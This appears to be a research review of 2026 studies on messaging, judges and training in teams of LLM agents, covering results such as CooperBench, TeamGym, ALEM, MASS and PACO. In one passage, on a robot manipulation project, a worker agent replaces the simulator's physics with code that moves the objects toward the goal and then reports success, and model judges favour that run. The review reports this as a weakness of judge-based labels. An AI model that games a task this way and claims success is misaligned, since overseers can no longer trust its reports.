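*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, all newer than the 2025 models in CooperBench. Sol is the strongest, followed by Terra and then Luna, which is also the cheapest. The agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a version they can run but whose code they cannot read. A lead agent assigns subtasks to workers, usually four or five, and each worker reports back when it has finished. The researchers then added a tool that let all agents message one another during the work, and compared the teams' scores on hidden tests with and without it.

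When the lead had little guidance on how to delegate, teams on all three models sent 7 to 9 messages per task. Sol teams wrote about 13,700 characters in those messages and Luna teams about 4,000. Sol and Terra teams scored the same with the tool as without it, within the margin of error, while Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it.

In a pool of runs from Sol and Luna teams, the successful runs would probably contain much more messaging, because Sol is the better programmer. Training on that difference could add to DPO's existing bias towards longer messages, even though the messaging tool didn't raise either team's score.

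This result covers only the additional messages. In Sol teams with detailed guidance, 84% of them went from workers to the lead, which would receive each worker's report anyway. The reports themselves could be valuable. When Sol workers explored the original program's behaviour and the lead then wrote the code itself, the team scored as well as one that used workers at every stage, and cost half as much. With a Sol lead and Luna workers, adding explorers kept raising the score, while adding workers that wrote or tested code stopped helping beyond four. Samway and colleagues explain that explorers kept learning new things about the program, whereas the others divided up work that the lead could already manage.

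### What a model judge makes of team conversations

A developer who distrusts outcome labels might ask a language model to judge the conversations instead, but one result suggests caution. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analysed 222 rescue missions that teams of three people played in the video game Minecraft. Software sorted the transcripts into eight clusters by topic without access to the scores, yet the clusters' average scores ranged from 421 to 635.

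The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to give each of the eight clusters a two-word label. With a general request, all the labels were positive. When the researchers described the task and asked for labels that reflected performance, the model still named the worst cluster "Good Communication" and the second worst "Very Effective". The labels became negative only after the researchers supplied each cluster's average score and rank. The model then named the worst cluster "Chaotic Efforts" and the fourth-ranked cluster "Rank-4 Team", so it seems to have been restating the ranking.

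If such a judge labeled preferences from messages alone, it could mark poor communication as good. If it also knew the team's result, its labels would tend to match that result and add little to ordinary outcome labels.

However, the test covered only one model, small enough to run locally, with three kinds of prompt, and Jalal-Kamali and colleagues say that frontier models may do better. Naming a cluster of long transcripts also differs from choosing between two messages about the same task. In the adviser experiments, GPT-4o's ratings of single messages were a reasonable guide to average quality.

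The better clusters partly reflect how people talk after some practice. Every team played two missions, and 86% of the missions in the best cluster were second attempts. In the clusters ranked fifth to seventh, between 84% and 91% were first attempts. This is a reason for caution about copying good teams, because a new team could imitate the way they talk without having practiced.

The link between talk and performance also varied by task. Cluster membership accounted for 18.5% of the variation in rescue scores and 44.3% in a bomb-disposal game where teams could talk only while planning. It accounted for 14.8% in the DeliData card puzzles, which supplied the discussions used in the adviser experiments.

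Tone is another feature that a judge could reward. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) wrote prompts that described agents as either very kind and cooperative or very unkind and uncooperative. Teams of three agents then wrote code together. The kind description had no significant effect on the coding results of any of the four models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1.

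Asking for more warmth also hardly changed how most of the agents wrote. Among GPT-4o agents, the share of remarks that accepted a teammate's contribution rose only from 56% to 58%. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained these models to be about as agreeable as they can be. The experiment therefore shows that asking for more warmth achieves little in coding, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of warmth itself.

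The hostile description is a better test of tone because it changed the conversations sharply. GPT-4o's share of accepting remarks fell to 7%, and disagreements rose from almost none to 45%. A model judge scored the teams' planning much lower. Yet the number of coding milestones reached dropped clearly only for Grok-3, from 14.4 to 10.9, with no significant fall for the other three models. Preference labels based on the planning scores would therefore have penalised hostile teams, for most of the models, more than their code justified.

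There were only five coding tasks, so a real but smaller loss, such as DeepSeek's fall from 10.7 to 8.8, could have gone undetected. A language model also scored the milestones, so even the coding results depend on its judgment.

Tone mattered more when teams of five agents wrote research proposals. GPT-4o's milestone score fell from 10.5 to 3.5 with the hostile description, and the scores of Grok-3 and DeepSeek also fell sharply. Some of the drop came from the loaded adjectives in the prompt. When Keluskar and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o agents to be direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, the score was 8.9. With this milder wording, Grok-3 and DeepSeek still scored close to what they had with the hostile description.

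### Testing whether the partner acts on a message

A message can be accurate and specific without changing anything the partner does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction between positive signalling, where an agent's messages carry information about what it has observed or will do, and positive listening, where the messages change the partner's behaviour. They trained small neural networks to play simple games and found agents whose messages matched their own actions but had no effect on the other player. In many of the failed CooperBench runs, one agent likewise described its plan and the other carried on regardless.

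Positive listening can be measured by replaying a run from the moment before the partner reads a message, once with the message and once without it. If $R$ is the team's result, the effect of message $m$ is

$$\text{effect}(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{partner receives } m] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{partner receives nothing}]$$

In the delivery example, the list of loading days raises B's chance of booking the right day from 0.5 to 1, so its effect is 0.5. The cheerful greeting leaves the chance at 0.5, so its effect is 0.

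Deleting a message removes both its form and its content, and a partner that expects a message may react to the silence, for instance by asking for one. The experimenter can avoid this problem by swapping in a list that A wrote for a different delivery, which keeps the length, tone and layout the same and changes only the facts. Whether B still books Wednesday or now books the wrong day then shows whether it was relying on the list. The swap does not measure how much the list helped B, though, because false information can leave B worse off than no information.

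Replays require a lot of computation when results vary from run to run. An experimenter needs roughly 200 replays of each version to detect a rise from 50% to 60% at about twice the standard error, and a conversation may contain dozens of messages to test. Repeated messages can also hide an effect. If A sends the loading days twice, removing either copy alone changes nothing, although removing both would change the result.

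Switching off all messages, as in CooperBench and the GPT-5.6 experiments, takes much less compute. But the average effect can be near zero because helpful and harmful messages cancel each other out. A developer could look for the helpful ones by replaying only certain kinds of message, such as opening plans or final status reports, and averaging over many runs.

### Comparing a message with what the partner needed

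For some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what the partner needed to know. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), two agents check whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If each reports its honest estimate of the probability that the two match, both will always say 50%, whichever type they have seen. They can be certain of the answer if they report the types instead.

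Chu and Shen measure how much such estimates leave out:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

$Y$ is the correct answer, $S$ is what all the agents know, $P$ is the set of estimates and $U$ is all the private evidence. $H$ is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reasoner, measured as the lowest average log loss. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. For the connectors, the estimates leave a loss of log 2, or 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. The private evidence leaves no loss, so $\Delta_P$ is 0.693.

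The calculation also predicted a real model's loss. In all nine versions of a sensor-reading task, Qwen3.5-27B's extra loss from using estimates was within 0.020 of $\Delta_P$. In a harder connector task that added capacity and temperature, combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. The estimates were brief, clear and correct, so a judge who looked only at them would find little to criticise.

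A second task tests whether agents choose the right facts to send. One agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no repair decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. They have 64 tokens for their messages. When the agent with the code spoke first, Qwen3.5-27B teams answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to choose entries without knowing the code, they answered 69 correctly, but the relevant entry had reached the final reader in only 19 cases, and the other correct answers were guesses.

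Success in this task depended on asking a question, so it would be a mistake to copy the lower share of questions in conflict-free CooperBench runs. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, had trouble because it did not ask. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the code never reached the agent with the manual, usually because the first agent sent an empty message. The final reader answered correctly whenever it received both the code and the matching entry.

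These failures would be hard to spot from the form of the messages. All 4,992 messages that Chu and Shen checked from each Qwen model followed the rules on format and length, including those that omitted something essential. In the connector task, Qwen3.5-27B made seven errors when agents took turns sending facts. A necessary fact was missing each time, and the model answered all seven cases correctly once it had every fact. The rules of the exchange contributed to these errors, since they advised the first speaker to send no more than two facts when it had three that mattered.

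Sometimes the reader failed even though the message was complete. In 25 cases, Qwen3.5-27B was the reader and received a manual of 1,024 entries in a compressed code. It answered 22 correctly. When it was given the same messages and allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. Labels based on the first results would have marked three adequate messages as bad.

This method works only if someone knows the full set of relevant facts and their probabilities. Chu and Shen built their tasks that way, and software copied the values that agents selected, so no agent could misstate a fact. In a real software project, nobody can list in advance everything a partner will need. Developers could still use such tasks to check whether a trained model's messages contain more of the necessary facts than the base model's, or only look more like a good team's messages.

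### Tracing a result back through the log

*AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks with several agents, uses a method that takes less work because it needs neither replays nor a list of necessary facts. It starts from the actions that directly achieved the goal. For each one, a language model checks every earlier action and identifies those that enabled it or contributed to it. These are added to the set of contributors, and the model repeats the check for each of them. Chat messages count as actions.

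The benchmark then calculates the share of actions that are in the contributing set, for the whole team and for each agent. If a team took 200 actions and 80 contributed, its share is 40%. An agent that sends many irrelevant messages lowers its share, so the measure discourages some of the chatter that outcome labels would reward.

Its main weakness is that a language model labels what caused what, with no experiment to test those labels. If B books the right day by luck after the cheerful greeting, a model could easily label the greeting as a contributor because it started the conversation. All contributing messages also count equally, whether they saved the project or helped slightly.

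To save computation, the method can ignore actions that happened long before the one in question, or that involved a different place, resource or channel. The analysis could then miss a warning that mattered only hours later. Failed runs are also hard to score because they have no successful final action to start from. The method is therefore better for choosing messages to replay than for labelling preference pairs by itself.

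## Tests with new tasks, new partners and untrained controls

A habit that distinguishes successful runs in one set of logs may not help with a different task or partner. A trained team's advantage may also shrink once the base model gets better instructions. Five studies from 2026 are relevant to these possibilities, but none used preference training. They cover reinforcement learning, SFT, rewritten instructions and models with no team training, so they apply to DPO only by analogy. Among preference-trained models, Hua and colleagues' speakers still show the clearest transfer to a new task. They learned from television scripts and then shortened their messages in a reference game.

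### Consulting everyone about a new set of contracts

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built team problems from real documents such as contracts, company filings and tax rules. Each problem has a set of facts that together settle the answer, and removing any one leaves it in doubt. The facts were divided among several agents. On average, eight untrained models succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often when the facts were split across a team than when one agent had them all. Success fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the documents themselves.

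The training experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO, with GPT-5.5's score for the team's final answer as the reward. In the first experiment, a coordinator questioned the participants one at a time, each replied from its own share of the documents, and the coordinator wrote the answer. The researchers trained these teams on questions about contracts and then tested them on 26 held-out questions about merger agreements.

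Two-stage training updates the participants while the coordinator stays fixed, then updates the coordinator. It raised the score on 36 contract questions from 12.1% to 16.8% after the first stage and 23.3% after the second. Joint training, which updates both roles together, raised the score from 12.0% to 22.4%. The table shows how the coordinators behaved on the same 36 questions.

| Training | Score (%) | Coordinator asked everyone (%) | Words per query | First query copied the problem (%) |
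|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Two-stage | 23.3 | 66.7 | 48.0 | 88.6 |
| Joint | 22.4 | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |

The two trained coordinators reached almost the same score with nearly opposite habits. One asked everyone a short question, while the other left someone out in a third of cases and usually pasted the whole problem into its first query. Neither habit can be necessary for the higher score, although a developer who collected successful runs from only one team might easily think that team's habit was.

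The gain from two-stage training disappeared on the merger agreements. The jointly trained coordinator still consulted everyone and received replies from all of them in all 26 cases, compared with 20 before training. But the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%, about an eighth of one problem.

The merger questions may have been too hard for a model of this size. The untrained agents scored only 5%, probably because they often failed to find or understand the relevant clauses, and asking another participant does not help if it has missed the clause too. The contract gains may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same 36 questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Each result comes from a single training run.

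Consulting everyone can even be harmful, because an agent that had learned to do so would also collect messages from participants who lack the necessary facts. In a test with untrained models on 44 tax problems, some participants had none of these facts, and all participants replied at once. When the researchers gave the uninformed participants documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. The researchers then reran only the final decision, using the same messages. The model succeeded in 21.2% of cases with the uninformed participants' messages included and in 68.9% without them.

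### A gain that survived a change of team size

TeamGym's second experiment had a better result. It used questions about company finances and had no coordinator. Each participant received one of the necessary facts directly, and whoever was speaking either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and gave the answer. Part of the training data came from FinLongDocQA, a set of questions about long financial reports, but that part included only problems for teams of two or three. On 40 new problems for teams of four, the score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, a gain of about three problems. This shows transfer to a larger team, though the questions came from the same source.

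After training, every agent spoke in 82.5% of the four-member discussions, up from 62.5%. To test whether the discussions had also become more informative, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the transcripts from before and after training and make the decisions itself.

GPT-5.5 scored 12.6 points higher with the trained agents' transcripts on FinDVer, a second set of financial questions that had also supplied training problems. The share of necessary facts in those transcripts was also 15.9 points higher. On the four-member problems, neither measure changed by more than chance could explain. The trained teams did reach a final decision more often, which probably accounts for some of their higher score. Finishing more often is an improvement, but a different one from telling a partner more of what it needs.

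### Teams made up of different models

A change of partner is harder to study, because a new partner may differ in ability as well as being unfamiliar. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tried to separate the effects of ability and unfamiliarity with ALEM, a survival game in which agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require two or more agents to act on the same target at the same moment, and others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. ALEM scores these coordination tasks separately from the rest of the game, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

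None of the 13 language models in the study had been trained for the game or for teamwork in it. Messages mattered in this game, unlike in the CooperBench coding tasks after merge repairs. Without messages, the coordination score of a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5 to 5.3 on the hardest setting, and that of a Gemma 4 31B team fell from 8.8 to 3.8. Scores on the rest of the game changed less.

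Tessera and colleagues then tested six mixed teams of three agents in that setting. The baseline for each mixed team was the average score of three same-model teams, one for each of its models. The table shows the baseline, the mixed team's score and the score of the weakest same-model team. The mixed teams' scores are calculated from the differences that the study reports.

| Mixed team | Average of same-model teams | Mixed team's score | Weakest same-model team |
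|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| The same models, with Gemini as miner | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

All six mixed teams coordinated worse than their baselines, by 3.3 points on average, while five of the six did better on the rest of the game. The average is a demanding baseline, however, because the weakest member may limit the team when a task needs everyone to act at once, even if they all communicate in the same way. That could explain the results of the first three teams, which stayed well above their weakest model's score.

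It cannot explain why the team with Gemini as warrior scored only 5.0, although each of its three models scored at least 8.8 with copies of itself. Changing the roles raised the score to 8.6, so part of the loss came from how the roles were assigned.

Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may have had to reconcile different conventions and planning horizons. Messages in same-model teams give this idea some support. Gemini agents tried to coordinate timing in 35.7% of their messages and Gemma 31B agents in 21.7%, so a Gemini agent may expect more timing information than a Gemma partner sends. Nobody tested whether this difference caused the losses. The researchers treat the result as initial evidence because most teams had only ten runs and the study used one game.

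Preference training could make this problem worse. Optima, for example, trains one model to play both agents, so every preferred message has worked with a reader that shares the writer's habits. Training could also help, if the preferred messages are explicit enough for anyone to follow. The five studies do not show which is more likely, because none of them tested a preference-trained agent with an unfamiliar partner. The closest evidence comes from Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained a speaker with one listener model and found that people also understood its descriptions.

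A proper test would also have to give the base model a new partner, since ALEM's untrained agents already lost points in mixed teams. Suppose a trained pair succeeds in 80% of runs and an untrained pair in 60%. A study that reported only this comparison would show a gain of 20 points. With a new partner, the trained agent succeeds in 50% of runs and the untrained agent in 55%. The trained agent loses 30 points and the untrained agent 5, so training has improved results with the familiar partner but worsened them with the new one.

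TeamGym includes a limited test of this kind. On 40 validation problems, the researchers replayed the discussions up to the final decision, then had either the trained or the untrained model make it. After trained agents' discussions, the untrained model scored 56.6% and the trained one 56.8%. After untrained agents' discussions, they scored 50.0% and 49.4%, respectively. The trained agents' discussions were therefore about as useful to the untrained model as to the trained one. However, training had started from that same untrained model, so the trained agents' way of writing was probably similar to its own.

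### Giving the base model the same instruction

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own best team runs from long research projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics. They then checked how much of the gain remained when the base model was also told to work as a team.

Their method, MASS, first searches for a good way to organise copies of the model on each project. The model writes a plan that specifies the roles, each worker's instructions, what each worker must report back and the order of work. It carries out the plan, compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan. The model then runs the best plan 18 times per project and compares the finished results in pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these comparisons into a ranking, and the top 15 runs become training examples. Eight projects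 supplied 119 examples, after the researchers excluded a run that had stopped early. They also deleted the plan from the coordinator's prompt so that the model would learn to organise a team without one.

MASS trains the model with SFT. It uses the same formula for paired comparisons as DPO, but only to select which runs the model learns to copy, and the model never trains on a rejected run.

When the trained and base models received only the task description, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model's work in 62.4% of judgments on 11 projects. They preferred it in 65.6% of judgments on the eight projects it had trained on and 53.9% on the three new ones. The trained model delegated work to another agent in 48 of 110 runs, while the base model did so in one.

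For the control, Lee and colleagues gave both models the same general instructions for organising a team. The models were to choose three to six specialist roles, run each as a separate agent, write assignments that a worker could follow without seeing anything else, and check each result before building on it. The instructions included no plan for the particular project.

| Prompt | Base model delegated | Trained model delegated | Judgments won by trained model (%) |
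|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 1 of 110 runs | 48 of 110 runs | 62.4 |
| Task description and team instruction | 110 of 110 runs | 110 of 110 runs | 53.5 |

With the instruction, the base model also passed code from one worker to another in 103 runs, compared with 106 for the trained model. The trained model's lead over an even split fell from 12.4 points to 3.5. Each comparison covers 110 pairs of results, with six judgments per pair. If we count each pair once, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

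Lee and colleagues conclude that training mainly got the model to use coordination skills the base model already had. This still has some value, because users do not always think to ask for a team. But a developer who can add a paragraph to the prompt may get most of the benefit without training.

The control does not compare the instructed base model with the trained model working from the task description alone, which is the choice such a developer faces. The researchers came closer when they compared the trained model's results, produced without a plan, with highly ranked results from the base model using the best plan for each project. The trained model won only 17.3% of judgments. This comparison favoured the base model, because its results on the training projects came from its best runs. Team runs also generated about 2.4 times as many tokens as single-agent runs. Even so, the gap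 is large enough to suggest that training captured only part of what good instructions can achieve.

The control also covers only the first round of training. After a second round, the model delegated in 87 of 110 runs and won 69.9% of judgments against the base model on the three new projects. Its advantage might have held up better under a shared instruction than the first-round model's did, but the study does not report that test.

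On public benchmarks, the gains again came partly from finishing more often. In MLR-Bench, agents carry out machine-learning research and write a paper, and a missing paper scores zero. The average score rose from 1.58 out of 10 for the base model to 2.40 after two rounds, and the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60. The average among delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two averages cover different sets of papers. None of the models delegated work on this benchmark, so better teamwork cannot explain the gain. Scores fell by one or two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, two programming benchmarks with automatic tests.

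A robot manipulation project shows a weakness of relying on judges. The trained model's simulated robot failed to push an object and pull a lever, so the model asked a worker to revise the simulator. The worker replaced the physical movement with code that placed the objects nearer the goal, then reported success. Judges favoured this result in five of the six judgments, so such a run could easily become a preferred example in preference training.

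### Rewriting instructions at both ends of a channel

If instructions can bring out coordination, developers can also optimise the instructions without changing the weights. *TeamGym* gives a simple example. When one participant held most of the facts, untrained Qwen3 teams with a coordinator fell further behind teams that spoke in turn, because the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only some of what that participant knew. The additional gap disappeared when the researchers replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute".

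PACO, the method in *From Agents to Edges* that adjusts both the sender and the receiver, automates this kind of revision. The paper uses an example to show why both matter. One agent sees the values 10 and 10, and its partner sees 100. If the first agent reports only its mean of 10, the partner cannot work out the overall mean because it doesn't know how many values the first agent saw. If the partner gets the count but ignores it and averages the two means, it answers 55 instead of 40.

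PACO selects one channel at a time, and a language model proposes new instructions for both ends. The whole team then answers a small batch of questions with each proposal. Based on what happened, the language model proposes further revisions, which the team also tries. PACO continues the search from versions that improve the team's final answers on additional questions. The labels come from outcomes, as in preference training on successful runs, but they apply to instructions that a developer can read and edit.

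The experiments used a chain of four GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Only the first two saw the evidence, and each agent could read only the message from the one before it. The researchers optimised the instructions on 500 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and, with no further changes, on two other datasets. DROP requires calculation and comparison over a text, and MuSiQue requires several facts per question. The table gives F1 scores for the answers. PACT is a fixed format for compact messages that needs no optimisation, and MASPO is a competing method for optimising prompts.

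| Instructions | HotpotQA | DROP | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.6 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| PACT | 65.5 | 45.5 | 37.9 |
| MASPO | 46.4 | 15.7 | 25.1 |
| PACO | 72.2 | 55.0 | 45.1 |

PACT alone produced more than three quarters of PACO's gain on HotpotQA, so a sensible message format would be a strong baseline for any trained team. On DROP it produced only a quarter of the gain, so the instructions PACO had learned were useful beyond the dataset they came from. MASPO's instructions improved results on HotpotQA but worsened them on both other datasets. The paper suggests that MASPO did worse partly because a language model supplies its rewards, which may diverge from the task's own score.

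In one HotpotQA case, the first agent originally sent a complete, correct sentence about a basketball trade, but the second agent reversed the direction of the trade. With PACO's instructions, the first agent wrote the player's name, an arrow and his new team, and the second agent read it correctly.

PACO gained 31 points on HotpotQA, similar to the 27 points Optima gained by training the weights. The two studies used different models and teams, and PACO's experiments include no team with trained weights, so this comparison does not show that either method is better. PACO also increased the tokens used per HotpotQA question by a third. Its results show that frozen models can improve greatly on the kind of task where Optima's training helped most.

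### Frozen and trained versions of one method

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a frozen and a trained version of the same coordination method. The method addresses the problem in the earlier Paris and Rome example, where two conventions work equally well and a team may switch between them during training.

Their remedy rewards each agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. In their simplest example, two agents each choose L or R. They earn 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R and nothing if they differ. If $x$ is the probability that the partner chooses L, an agent's own probability of choosing L becomes

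$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{x - 0.7(1-x)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward for randomness. A stable convention is a value of $x$ that this formula returns unchanged. With a small $\alpha$ there are three, including one in which both agents usually choose R and so settle for the lower payoff. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.26, only one remains, in which each agent chooses L about 97% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ further makes the agents more random and lowers their payoff. For large language models, the researchers could not check the condition that guarantees a single convention, so they relied on indirect signs of stability.

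The frozen version, DICE-PC, uses a small trained network to adjust the prompts of language models whose weights stay fixed. The trained version, DICE-FT, also uses reinforcement learning to adjust the models through small sets of added weights. In the main set-up, a coordinator sends one strategy message of at most 70 tokens, three agents answer separately, and the coordinator combines their answers. Training for the reasoning benchmarks took about 6 GPU-hours for DICE-PC and 18 for DICE-FT.

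Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC, which keeps the model's weights frozen, scored 4.3 points higher on average than other methods that control prompts, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than other fine-tuning methods. The two gains are measured from different baselines, so they don't show that training the weights doubled the benefit. For example, if the competing prompt methods averaged 60% and the competing fine-tuning methods 50%, DICE-PC would reach 64.3% and DICE-FT only 58.5%.
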